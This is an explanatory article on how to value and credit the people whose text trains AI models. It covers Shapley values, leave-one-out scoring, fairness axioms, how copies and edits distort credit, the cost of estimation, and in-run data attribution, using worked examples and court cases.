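# Crediting data contributors when content is copied, edited and reused

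## What it means to credit someone for training data

Crediting data contributors means working out how far each person whose text or images helped train an AI model is responsible for what the model can do, and perhaps what a developer owes that person for it. The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might divide a gain its members made together. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) applied it to machine learning in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* while building a data market with a large American hospital. Patients would submit part of their medical records, analysts would pay to train a model on them, and the payment had to be divided fairly among the patients.

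The same problem is harder for text used to train language models. The collections are far larger, developers often gather them without the writers' knowledge, and much of the text repeats or reworks other text in the same collection.

### How a model learns from collected text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how training adjusts them. Developers convert text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Training on a Jane Austen sentence that begins "There are few people" raises the probability of "people" after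 "There are few", while training on a children's book that contains "There are few sights" adjusts the same weights to make "sights" more likely.

In most models, every training document adjusts the same weights, so no part of the model holds only one writer's contribution, and the model's performance depends on all the documents together. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, a design that trains separate parts of a model on separate owners' data.

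Training sets typically run from 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and most draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion web pages. Few developers publish the make-up of their data, but the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) lists a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens: 76% web pages, 14% academic documents, 7% code, and 0.04% Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. Such percentages mostly reflect the developers' choices, so they aren't shares of credit. The Allen Institute repeated the web pages it rated best up to seven times and discarded those it rated worst.

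### Coalitions and marginal contributions

Researchers go beyond counting tokens by asking how a model would have differed with less data. A coalition is any subset of the contributors, considered as if only their data were available. The utility function, *v*, assigns each coalition a number, such as the test accuracy of a model trained on its data. A contributor's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in *v* when that contributor joins it.

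Suppose Dana and Eli have each written a guide to repairing bicycles, and *v* counts points on a test of repair questions. With neither guide the model scores 0, with Dana's alone 40, with Eli's alone 30, and with both 50. Dana's marginal contribution is 40 if she joins an empty coalition and 20 if she joins Eli. Eli's is 30 or 10. The guides overlap, so whoever comes second adds less, and "what Dana contributed" has no single answer until somebody decides how to combine the 40 and the 20. (The Shapley value combines them by averaging over every order in which the contributors could join.)

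### Why removing one file at a time misleads

The simplest rule ignores all coalitions but one. Leave-one-out takes the full dataset *D*, removes contributor *i*, retrains the model and records the loss:

*v*(*D*) − *v*(*D* without *i*)

One way to credit a person is by their marginal contribution if they join last. This is appealing because it seems to measure exactly what the model would lose without their data. But the losses calculated for each person may not add up to a sensible total.

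| | Dana alone | Eli alone | Both | Dana's leave-one-out score | Eli's leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guides overlap in part | 40 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Guides are identical | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Files work only together | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

When the guides partly overlap, the scores sum to 30 although the model gained 50, because the material that both guides cover counts toward neither score. When the guides are identical, each scores zero because removing one leaves the same material in the other, yet removing both would eliminate everything the model learned about bicycles. The bottom row shows the opposite error. If Dana has a set of questions and Eli has the matching answers, and neither file is useful alone, each gets credit for the whole gain of 40, so the scores sum to twice the gain.

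Leave-one-out scores can fall to zero even when the files are not word-for-word copies. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) gives a short proof for data that fall into groups, where one example from a group is enough for the model to handle that group. If every group has at least two examples, deleting any single one leaves its group covered, so every example scores zero. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, show the effect on a small classifier that labels each new point by a vote among the five nearest training points. In their illustration, only three training points had nonzero leave-one-out scores, and these also fell to zero after the researchers copied every point once.

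The size of a training set has a similar effect, because one document among billions rarely changes a test score by a measurable amount. A post by nickmvincent quotes a Vanity Fair article on an expert witness for Meta, who put the influence of a single book on benchmark performance at less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise". The figure may well be right, but the witness could have said the same of each book in turn, and it would not follow that Meta could have done without all of them. The judge's order in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, starts from the premise that a model's performance depends on the amount and quality of its training data. That premise and the witness's figure can both be true, because leave-one-out measures only the effect of removing a single book, not the effect of removing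 many together.

Leave-one-out scoring also does poorly at the simpler task of finding mislabeled examples. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, planted wrong labels in three datasets and inspected the examples from the lowest score upwards. Leave-one-out scores worked reasonably well on a simple statistical model, but on the other two models they did about as well as inspecting examples at random.

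### Four questions that people run together

Even a better formula would settle only one of several things that people mean by credit.

Authorship is a historical fact about who wrote the content, and it stays the same whether or not anyone trains a model on that content.

Attribution means identifying which training data influenced a particular output. Resemblance is weak evidence of influence because, as Wührl and colleagues stress, an output can be similar to a training text that the model didn't rely on. Causal methods instead estimate how the output would change if developers removed or reweighted some of the data. The texts these methods identify may seem unrelated to the output.

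Valuation concerns how much the data added to the model's performance. A poem that a model can recite has clearly influenced the recitation but may not improve any test score, so attribution and valuation can differ for the same text. Value also depends on the task. In Stanford HAI's *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021), James Zou gives the example that blood sugar readings matter more than blood pressure for predicting diabetes, and that the ranking might reverse for heart disease. Ghorbani and Zou state that a datum's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. This last dependence causes most of the difficulty with copied content, because strangers can change the measured value of Ann's essay by uploading more copies of it.

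Entitlement is the question of who is owed money, which law, contract or policy has to answer. Even a correct valuation would not be enough to set prices. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) shows that when a buyer pays sellers according to leave-one-out scores, sellers gain by misreporting what their data cost them.

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows that compensation can depend on who owns a book's copyright, rather than on who wrote it or how much it influenced a model. Three authors accused the AI company Anthropic of downloading more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, claimants must be the "legal or beneficial copyright owner" of a listed book. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reports a flat award of about $3,000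 for each claimed work, which is split equally by default between author and publisher for traditionally published books. A textbook that improved the model's chemistry answers would earn the same as a novel that had no measurable effect, and claimants don't have to identify an output that their book influenced. Albanese (2026), in *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process*, describes textbook authors objecting to the splits with publishers and to a claims process that they say favours the side with more resources.

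### Reposts, edits and model-generated derivatives

Much of the material in a training set has a lineage, meaning a history of what its makers copied, edited or generated from what.

A repost is an unchanged copy of an earlier text under another name or at another address. An edit keeps some or all of an earlier text and changes or adds to it, as when someone corrects an encyclopedia entry or expands a tutorial. It often also reuses the plan and research behind the passages it rewrites. A model-generated derivative is text that a model produced from earlier work, which was either in its training data or in a user's prompt. It can take facts, arguments or style from its source without sharing a single sentence with it, in which case a search for matching words won't find it.

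Text on the web is often copied. *Olmo 3* reports that 67% of its 38.7 billion filtered web pages were exact duplicates. Of the remaining pages, 23% were near-copies, such as the same document on several sites with a different header or footer. Some of this duplication came from crawling the same site repeatedly rather than from reposting. Removing the near-copies affects credit because *Olmo 3* kept only the page with the latest crawl date from each cluster, and that page may well belong to someone other than the original author.

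### Ann, Ben and Cat

A small example shows why lineage matters. Ann writes a text worth 60 to a model. Ben publishes an edited version that contains all of Ann's text and adds material worth another 30. Cat reposts Ann's text unchanged. All three files are in the training set, and their total value is 90 because a second copy of the same words adds nothing.

One way to measure what the model would have lost without Ann is to delete her file and keep every other file, including those that contain the same text. This is the file counterfactual. Ben's file still holds everything Ann wrote, so the model still scores 90 and the loss is zero. Deleting Cat's file doesn't lower the score either. Deleting Ben's lowers it by 30, because his additions exist nowhere else. The individual losses add up to 30 of the 90 points, and none of them includes the 60 points that Ann's words added.

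The author counterfactual removes Ann's contribution together with everything that others built on it. Without Ann, there is no text for Ben to edit or for Cat to repost, and the score falls from 90 to 0. Without Ben, the model keeps Ann's text and scores 60. Without Cat, it still scores 90. The losses are now 90, 30 and 0, which sum to 120, so they can't be used directly as each person's share of a total of 90.

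The choice changes the value of whole coalitions, and with it anything that a formula later computes from them.

| Contributors in the coalition | Utility, file counterfactual | Utility, author counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Ann | 60 | 60 |
| Ben | 90 | 0 |
| Cat | 60 | 0 |
| Ann and Ben | 90 | 90 |
| Ann and Cat | 60 | 60 |
| Ben and Cat | 90 | 0 |
| Ann, Ben and Cat | 90 | 90 |

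The two columns differ only where Ann is absent and someone who used her text is present. Neither column is wrong. A developer who already has Ben's file and is deciding whether to license Ann's needs the file counterfactual, because Ann's file would add nothing to that collection. But the file counterfactual gives an odd answer to someone who wants to know whose work made the 90 possible, since Cat alone counts for as much as Ann alone.

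The two counterfactuals also require different evidence. A developer can test the file counterfactual, at least in principle, by deleting files and retraining. The author counterfactual requires a record of who built on whom, and a judgement about what would have happened without a given author. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about a service that audits the labels in a dataset. Production records can show what the data achieved alone and what the audit then added, but they cannot show what the audit would be worth with no data to audit, so any rule that needs that number has to assume it. The zeros in the right-hand column are assumptions of this kind. If Ben would have written something of his own worth 50 without Ann's text, the model would have lost 40 rather than 90 without Ann.

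## The Shapley value and what its axioms assume

The Shapley value turns a table of coalition scores, like the one for Ann, Ben and Cat, into one number for each person. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, traces it to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 doctoral dissertation. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Researchers who put a value on training data usually start from it because it is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms, that many of them regard as fair. The mathematics is not in dispute, but it is less clear that the axioms are fair or that they settle who should receive the money.

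### The formula

Imagine that contributors hand over their data one at a time, in random order, and that each earns whatever their data adds to the score on arrival. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of those earnings over every possible order. With *n* contributors there are *n*! orders, where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1, so three people can join in six orders. If *P* is the set of people who join before contributor *i* in a given order, then

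φ(*i*) = (1 / *n*!) × the sum, over all orders, of [*v*(*P* with *i*) − *v*(*P*)]

Many orders repeat the same comparison, because what a contributor adds depends on who is already there and not on the sequence in which they came. Grouping the repeats gives an equivalent formula that runs over coalitions:

φ(*i*) = the sum, over all coalitions *S* without *i*, of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

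Here |*S*| is the number of people in *S*, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With three contributors, this fraction is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single person and 1/3 for the pair. Every coalition size has the same total weight, so what a person adds to an empty collection counts as much as what they add to everyone else's data.

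The six orders for Ann, Ben and Cat, under the file counterfactual, are these:

| Joining order | Ann adds | Ben adds | Cat adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cat | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Ann, Cat, Ben | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Ben, Ann, Cat | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Ben, Cat, Ann | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Cat, Ann, Ben | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Cat, Ben, Ann | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Average | 20 | 50 | 20 |

The Shapley values add up to the full 90, whereas the leave-one-out losses came to 30. But Cat, who wrote nothing, gets as much as Ann, and Ben gets two and a half times as much as Ann, although most of the value in his file comes from her words. This happens because Ann's words, worth 60, are in all three files, so each contributor gets a third of the 60. Ben also gets all 30 for his additions, which are only in his file.

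### The four axioms

An axiom here is a condition that a rule for dividing credit must meet in every game, where a game is a list of contributors and a utility function. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) gives the versions of the axioms that researchers use for data.

- Efficiency: the values of all contributors add up to *v*(*N*), where *N* is the whole group. A fund of $90 goes out in full, with nothing left over.
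- Symmetry: if *v*(*S* with *i*) = *v*(*S* with *j*) for every coalition *S* that contains neither *i* nor *j*, then φ(*i*) = φ(*j*). Two people with interchangeable data receive the same payment, whatever their names.
- Null player: if *v*(*S* with *i*) = *v*(*S*) for every coalition *S* without *i*, then φ(*i*) = 0. Somebody whose data never changes the score receives nothing. (Wang and Jia use a slightly broader version, in which a person who adds the same amount *c* to every coalition receives *c*.)
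- Linearity: for any utility functions *v* and *w* and any numbers *a* and *b*, a contributor's value under *av* + *bw* is *a* times their value under *v* plus *b* times their value under *w*. If a model earns money from a translation service and a coding tool, each contributor gets the same total whether the developer divides the two incomes separately or pools them first.

This form of the efficiency axiom assumes that the score with no data is zero. But a classifier that guesses between two equally common labels is right about half the time without any data, so the Shapley values divide only the improvement over that baseline.

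The division 20, 50, 20 satisfies all of these axioms. The payments add up to 90. Ann and Cat each add 60 to an empty collection and nothing to one that contains Ben's file, so symmetry requires that they be paid equally. Cat isn't a null player, since her file would be worth 60 if it were the only one. If a developer scores Ann's words and Ben's additions on separate tests, the two divisions are 20, 20, 20 and 0, 30, 0, which add up to 20, 50, 20. Anyone who finds this division unfair therefore has to object to an axiom or to the utility function.

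### Why only one rule meets all four

The proof breaks a game into simple pieces, called unanimity games, and shows that the axioms determine each person's share in every piece. In the unanimity game for a coalition *T*, the score is 1 if everyone in *T* is present and 0 otherwise. People outside *T* never change the score, so the null player axiom gives them 0. People inside *T* are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts, and efficiency makes those amounts add up to 1. Each member of *T* therefore receives 1 divided by the number of people in *T*.

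Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. Airiau starts the argument for this in *Cooperative Games* by noting that a game on *n* contributors consists of 2ⁿ − 1 scores, one for each non-empty coalition, and that there are equally many unanimity games. Since no unanimity game is a combination of the others, exactly one set of weights reproduces any given table of scores. By linearity, the division of any game is then the sum of the divisions forced in the unanimity games, with the same weights. The Shapley formula meets all four axioms, so it must give this division.

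Each person's weight is their own score, which is 60 for Ann, 90 for Ben and 60 for Cat. A larger coalition's weight is its score minus the weights of all the smaller coalitions inside it. Ann and Ben together score 90, so their weight as a pair is 90 − 60 − 90 = −60. The other two pairs also have a weight of −60, and all three people together have a weight of 60. Ann receives her own 60, loses 30 for each of her two pairs, and gains 20 as one of three, which leaves her with 20. The negative weights remove the double counting of her words.

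The lecture notes *The Shapley value* point out that the axioms are independent, so dropping any one of them leaves several rules that satisfy the rest. For example, splitting everything equally violates only the null player axiom.

This theorem assumes a rule that covers every possible game, but a developer has only one model and one utility function. The difference could matter, because *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975) shows that on some restricted classes of games, more than one rule satisfies Shapley's axioms. Neyman mostly resolved this problem in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989). He proved that for any single game, it is enough to apply the axioms to its subgames, in which only some of the players take part, and to sums and differences of those subgames. So the theorem doesn't depend on far-fetched games, but it does require a rule that also covers smaller groups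 of the same contributors.

### Objections to the axioms

Linearity is the hardest of the axioms to defend as a principle of fairness. Serrano writes that its additive part has "a lower normative content" than the other axioms and calls it a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. It does stop a developer from changing anyone's total by moving revenue between accounts, but that is a bookkeeping benefit, and few people would call a division method unjust only because it isn't linear.

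Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it also follows from other premises. Serrano describes a 1985 theorem in which H. P. Young replaced linearity and the null player axiom with marginality, the condition that a person whose marginal contributions are the same in two games receives the same payment in both. Basteck and Huettner (2023) replace additivity with immunity to manipulation, which means no coalition can raise its members' total payment by shifting worth among its own subgroups or by lowering its own worth. The Shapley value therefore doesn't rest on a technicality, but Ann is no better off, because marginality still ties her payment to what her file adds.

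The efficiency axiom doesn't specify which total the contributors share. The 90 could stand for test points, revenue, or profit after computing costs. The division also depends on who counts as a player. Suppose the developer joins the game as a fourth player, without whom nobody's data produces a model. The developer's marginal contribution is then the score of the contributors who have already joined, which averages 0, 70, 80 or 90 depending on whether the developer comes first, second, third or last. Averaging these gives the developer a Shapley value of 60, while Ben gets 20 and Ann and Cat get 5 each. All four axioms hold in both versions of the game, but adding the developer reduces the three contributors' combined share from 90 to 30.

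The symmetry axiom takes no account of who came first. Ann wrote the text and Cat copied it, but their files are interchangeable, so they must receive equal credit. A defender can answer that the fault lies in the utility function, since under the author counterfactual Cat becomes a null player and gets nothing, with no change to the axioms. (Another option is to give up symmetry and count only the joining orders in which sources come before copies.) Changing the utility function is a sound defence, but it concedes that somebody has to decide whether Ann and Cat are interchangeable before the axioms can apply, and that was the whole dispute. The null player axiom similarly takes no account of effort, so a year's work that never changes the score receives no credit.

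The theorem also requires a fixed list of contributors, which a web crawl doesn't supply. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, studied one data owner whose dataset stays the same while other owners, drawn from a common population, keep joining. They proved that the owner's value approaches a product of three things: the size of the dataset relative to the average, how far its contents differ from everyone else's in ways that affect the score, and a factor that shrinks roughly as log(*I*)/*I*, where *I* is the number of owners. Going from 10 owners to 1,000 cuts that factor from about 0.28 to 0.0075. The proof assumes that the score depends smoothly on the mix of data, so doubling every item would not change it. Language models benefit from more data, so the exact rate may not hold for them.

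Finally, the formula needs a score for every coalition. The table for Ann, Ben and Cat is complete only because its numbers are invented. A real developer has usually trained the final model only on everybody's data, and 30 contributors would form more than a billion other coalitions. Training a model on each would be expensive, and Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that many of the scores also have no settled meaning. In their example, an analyst fits a standard regression to 1,000 records with 100 variables each. With fewer than 100 records, the method has no unique answer. The analyst could switch to a modified method for small coalitions, or treat them as no better than having no data. Both choices are defensible, but they give different Shapley values. A language model trained on one person's essays poses the same problem,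 because no developer would train one that way.

### Dropping efficiency

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, showed that dropping the efficiency axiom leaves the family of semivalues, which average a person's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. The Shapley value is the only semivalue whose shares always add up to the exact total. Work on data also commonly uses the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power and gives every coalition the same weight, and Beta Shapley, which has two adjustable parameters that shift weight towards small or large coalitions. Leave-one-out is a semivalue too, with all its weight on the largest coalition a person can join.

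Applied to the running example, with parameters (4, 1) for Beta Shapley, they give:

| Rule | Weight on joining nobody, one person, two people | Ann | Ben | Cat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 15 | 45 | 15 | 75 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 150 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

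Ann and Cat tie in every row because all semivalues satisfy symmetry, so no choice of weights can distinguish an author from a copyist under the file counterfactual.

Someone who wants to remove the worst tenth of a dataset needs only a ranking, so the values don't have to add up to the total, as efficiency requires. Giving up efficiency allows a choice of weights that suit the problem. In large datasets, the Banzhaf value puts very little weight on tiny coalitions. When Diehl and Wilson varied the treatment of small coalitions, the Banzhaf rankings changed much less than the Shapley rankings.

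Paying contributors is a problem of fair division, for which Dubey, Neyman and Weber call efficiency a natural requirement. They dropped it because they wanted to describe a player's prospects in a given role. A developer could rescale the Banzhaf values to 18, 54 and 18 so that they add up to 90. The rescaled rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom but is not the Shapley value, so by the uniqueness theorem it must violate linearity. Contributors' totals could then depend on whether the developer pools its income before dividing it.

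### The core

The core is the set of stable divisions. A division is in the core if it distributes all of *v*(*N*) and gives the members of every coalition *S* at least *v*(*S*) in total, so that no group could do better by working alone. In the running example, Ann could get 60 alone, Ben 90 and Cat 60. These amounts add up to 210, but there are only 90 points to share, so the core is empty. Serrano reads an empty core as a sign of strong instability, since some group can always improve on any division the others propose.

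The usual remedy is the least core, which lets every coalition fall short of its claim by the same amount and makes that amount as small as possible. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an alternative that gives up linearity. Here the smallest possible shortfall is 40, and only the division 20, 50, 20 achieves it. This is also the Shapley division. The match is particular to this example, but it shows that Ann gains nothing by appealing to bargaining power, because Cat can offer a developer the same words.

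Under the author counterfactual, the core contains every division that gives Ann at least 60, Ben the rest and Cat nothing. Such a division would be stable in practice only if copyright or contracts stopped Ben and Cat from selling their files without Ann. The core also assumes that contributors can withhold their data, but a writer whose text is already in a developer's collection has little left to withhold.

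### The choice of score

Developers measure a model by test scores, but contributors want money, and how scores are converted into money affects each contributor's share. Suppose a model that scores 60 earns $40 and one that scores 90 earns $90. Ann and Cat then receive $13.33 each and Ben receives $63.33, although the developer would prefer the same models as before. Diehl and Wilson point out that any transformation that keeps models in the same order leaves the developer's choice of model unchanged but can redistribute the credit. Mean squared error and its square root, two common measures of error in regression, are related in this way.

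Their experiments covered three classification tasks and two regression tasks, with payouts scaled so that the average data point received one unit. On a credit dataset, they varied the size below which a coalition counted as having no model, up to a tenth of the data. That choice alone could change the median point's payout by about five units, and some points' by up to fifteen. Across all the datasets and choices they tested, between 2% and 5% of points could be either kept or removed when the lowest-valued tenth was cut, depending on the choice. Leave-one-out is unaffected by how small coalitions are treated because it never uses them, but it gives identical files zero. Diehl and Wilson conclude that the axioms make a division fair only relative to a utility function that the people affected have accepted. They add that a valuer acting in bad faith could search the defensible options for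 one that favours a chosen group.

Shapley rankings of training points can depend on which standard performance measure is used, even for the same task. Tamine and colleagues ranked points by their contribution to accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, and again by their contribution to the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Across eight public datasets, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.95 to −0.47, where 1 means identical order and −1 means exact reversal. On the credit dataset, which had the lowest correlation, points that ranked high under one measure tended to rank low under the other.

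The Banzhaf value scored higher than the Shapley value on seven of the eight datasets, including 0.87 on the credit data, but on the eighth it scored 0.40 against Shapley's 0.67. The experiments used only 100 training and 50 test examples from each dataset, so a few predictions could change either measure substantially. They show that the problem occurs, but give little idea of how severe it would be for a large language model.

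The Shapley value is linear, so when a developer's utility function is a weighted mix of two scores, such as how helpful and how harmless a model is, anyone can compute the Shapley values for each score once and combine them to get the values for any mix. Tamine and colleagues use this to measure how far the weights can shift before a given number of pairs of data points swap order in the ranking. A developer could publish that figure alongside the credit scores.

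### The choice of test questions

The test questions matter as much as how they are scored. If none of them covers what Ben added, his additions earn no credit and all three contributors receive 20. If he introduced mistakes that lowered the model's score by 15 points, he receives 5 and drops from first place to last.

The quality of the validation set, the examples held back for scoring, matters as well as its topic. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) kept the training data and the method fixed and changed only the validation set. They used a five-nearest-neighbour classifier, for which researchers can compute Shapley values without retraining on every coalition. They added random noise to the features of the validation examples, first in an artificial two-class dataset and then in six real ones, including speech sounds, newsgroup posts and credit card defaults.

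Noise shrank the training points' values towards zero. Their average fell, their spread narrowed, and fewer of them were positive. Efficiency would lead us to expect the lower average, because the values must add up to the model's performance and noise makes the model perform worse. The other two effects are more informative about how credit moves between people. Noise changes which training points are nearest to a validation example, and so which ones earn credit for it. When Shen and colleagues looked at two validation examples at a time, noise reduced the number of training points with positive values by about 700 if both examples lay well inside their classes. In the two set-ups with at least one example near the boundary between classes, the reductions were about 500 and 300.

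A contributor whose value drops from positive to zero or below would lose their whole payment, even though their data hadn't changed. The study reports shifts in the values but not in the rankings, so it doesn't show how often noise would move one contributor ahead of another. Shen and colleagues also propose a correction, which stretches the noisy values back to their original spread and then shifts them until the same share is positive as before. It brought the values much closer to the originals on all six real datasets. But the original spread and share come from the values under the clean validation set, so the correction requires someone to have computed those values already.

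## How far Shapley values can be computed for large models

All of these choices require computing Shapley values, which no developer can do exactly for a large language model with many contributors. The available methods either estimate the Shapley value from a sample of coalitions or replace it with a related quantity that takes less computation.

### Why exact values cost so much

The Shapley formula uses the scores of all 2ⁿ coalitions of *n* contributors. In general, the only way to score a coalition is to train a model on its data and test it, so 100 contributors would require about 10³⁰ training runs.

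*Local Shapley* (2026) proves that an algorithm that learns scores only by requesting them must request the score of every coalition it needs at least once, so it cannot skip any of those runs and still guarantee exact values. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cat, an algorithm that never requests Ben and Cat's joint score will give the same answer whether that score is 90 or 96. But the extra 6 points would lower Ann's Shapley value by 2 and raise Ben's and Cat's by 1 each, so the answer must be wrong in at least one case.

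Exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even when coalitions are easy to score. In a weighted voting game, each player holds some votes and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota, so scoring a coalition takes only addition. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that finding a player's Shapley value in such games is #P-complete, according to *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik or the Penrose-Banzhaf Power Index* (2024). #P-complete problems are counting problems at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and nobody has an efficient general method for either.

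*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) shows that approximating every Shapley value to within a constant factor, such as two, is also NP-hard. An algorithm with this guarantee would have to distinguish a utility function that is zero everywhere, whose Shapley values are all zero, from one that is nonzero only on a few hidden coalitions and has some nonzero Shapley values. To do so, it would have to find the hidden coalitions. Estimators therefore limit the absolute error instead, but this error can still be large relative to the values when they are tiny.

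### Estimating values from random coalitions

The simplest estimator is permutation sampling. It draws a random joining order, adds one contributor's data at a time, retrains after each addition and records the change in score. It then repeats this with new orders and averages each person's gains. Jia and colleagues give a number of orders that is always enough when scores lie between 0 and 1:

(2*n* / ε²) × ln(2*n* / δ)

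Here ε is the largest acceptable error, measured as the square root of the sum of the contributors' squared errors, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With 100 contributors, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 20,000 and the second is 8.3, which gives about 166,000 orders. Each order takes 100 training runs, for a total of 16.6 million runs. If the developer can update a model as new data arrive instead of starting again, each order takes only one pass through the data.

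Ghorbani and Zou shortened the procedure by truncation. They first score a model trained on everyone's data. In each random order, they stop once the score comes within a chosen tolerance of that full score, and contributors not yet added get zero credit for that order. In the order Ben, Ann, Cat, the score reaches 90 as soon as Ben joins, so the other two runs are unnecessary. The discarded gains in any one order add up to less than the tolerance. But with thousands of contributors, most may not have been added when the procedure stops, and truncation can erase much of the little credit they would have received.

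Permutation sampling uses each score for at most two people. Group testing, which Jia and colleagues adapted from the practice of testing pooled samples, uses it for everyone:

1. Draw a coalition size *k* with probability proportional to 1/*k* + 1/(*n* − *k*), which favours very small and very large coalitions.
2. Pick a random coalition of that size, train a model on its data and record the score.
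3. After many repetitions, compare each pair of contributors by the scores of coalitions that contained one of them but not the other. This estimates the difference between their Shapley values.
4. Find a set of values that fits all the differences and adds up to the full score.

Wang and Jia point out that this method makes less use of the data than it seems to, because a coalition that contains both members of a pair, or neither, carries no information about the difference between them. With 100 contributors, only about 19% of the coalitions help with any given pair. They also report that several studies found no clear advantage over permutation sampling in practice, since permutation sampling measures marginal contributions directly and its estimates vary less when *n* is small.

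Li, Yu and Low (2026) proved a sharper bound in *Adalina*. Their estimator also uses every score for every contributor. They remove a factor of log *n* by bounding the error of the whole list of values at once rather than one contributor at a time. The table compares the guarantees for the same example.

| Method | Growth in training runs | Runs for 100 contributors, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
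| Exact computation | 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰ |
| Permutation sampling | *n*² log *n* / ε² | 16.6 million |
| Group testing, as improved by Wang and Jia | *n* (log *n*)² / ε² | 3.2 million |
| Li and colleagues | *n* / ε² | 1.2 million |

These counts cover the worst possible utility function, and real ones usually need fewer runs. Even so, a Euclidean error of 0.1 spread evenly over 100 people is 0.01 each, which is at least as large as the average value, since the values add up to at most 1. Cutting the error to a tenth would take 100 times as many runs.

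### Nearest-neighbour models

Computing Shapley values for nearest-neighbour classifiers doesn't require sampling, because these classifiers have no weights to train. Suppose a classifier uses only the nearest example and has three training points, whose labels from nearest to farthest are right, wrong and right. The score is 1 if the classifier gives the right label and 0 otherwise.

The farthest point matters only if it joins before both others, which happens in a third of the orders, so its value is 1/3. From each point to the next nearer one, the value changes only when the label changes from right to wrong or back, and the size of the change depends only on the point's rank. The middle point gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The three values add up to 1. Computing the values for *n* points takes one sort and one pass, so the time grows as *n* log *n*.

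In *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, Lyu and Peng (2026) credit this result to a 2019 paper by Jia and others. Lyu and Peng extend exact computation to nearest-neighbour models that predict a number and give nearer neighbours more weight. With five neighbours, their algorithm values 100,000 training points against one test example in 8.5 seconds.

Exact Shapley values make it possible to check how accurate sampling is. In a test with ten test examples, permutation sampling was given the same computing time as the exact method. The correlation between its ranking and the exact one was 0.93 for 150 training points but only 0.34 for 100,000. Two sampling runs also disagreed about many of the points in the top tenth. A contributor paid by rank could therefore gain or lose money simply because the developer ran the estimator again.

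Researchers use simple models as stand-ins for larger ones, often by feeding them a large network's internal representations of the data. *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values* (2023) trains a linear classifier on a language model's representations, which amounts to training only the model's last layer. The resulting values can help choose training data, but they are exact or approximate Shapley values for the stand-in, and it is unclear how closely they match those for the full model.

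### Crediting data during a single training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, a method that avoids any retraining. It treats each update of the model's weights as a separate game whose players are the documents in the current batch. A coalition's score is the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) on some validation text that the update would cause if only the coalition's documents contributed to it. Because Shapley values are linear, a document's total value is the sum of its values over all the updates.

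What makes this cheap is that a single update barely moves the weights. The effect of a small move is almost a sum of separate effects, one for each document, and in a game of that kind everyone's Shapley value is simply their own effect. For one update, a document reduces the validation loss by approximately

learning rate × (validation gradient · document gradient)

A gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has two weights, the validation gradient is (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.01. A document with gradient (1, 1) reduces the loss by 0.03, while one with gradient (−1, 1) raises it by 0.01. A more accurate version adds a term for interactions within the batch, so that similar documents share credit.

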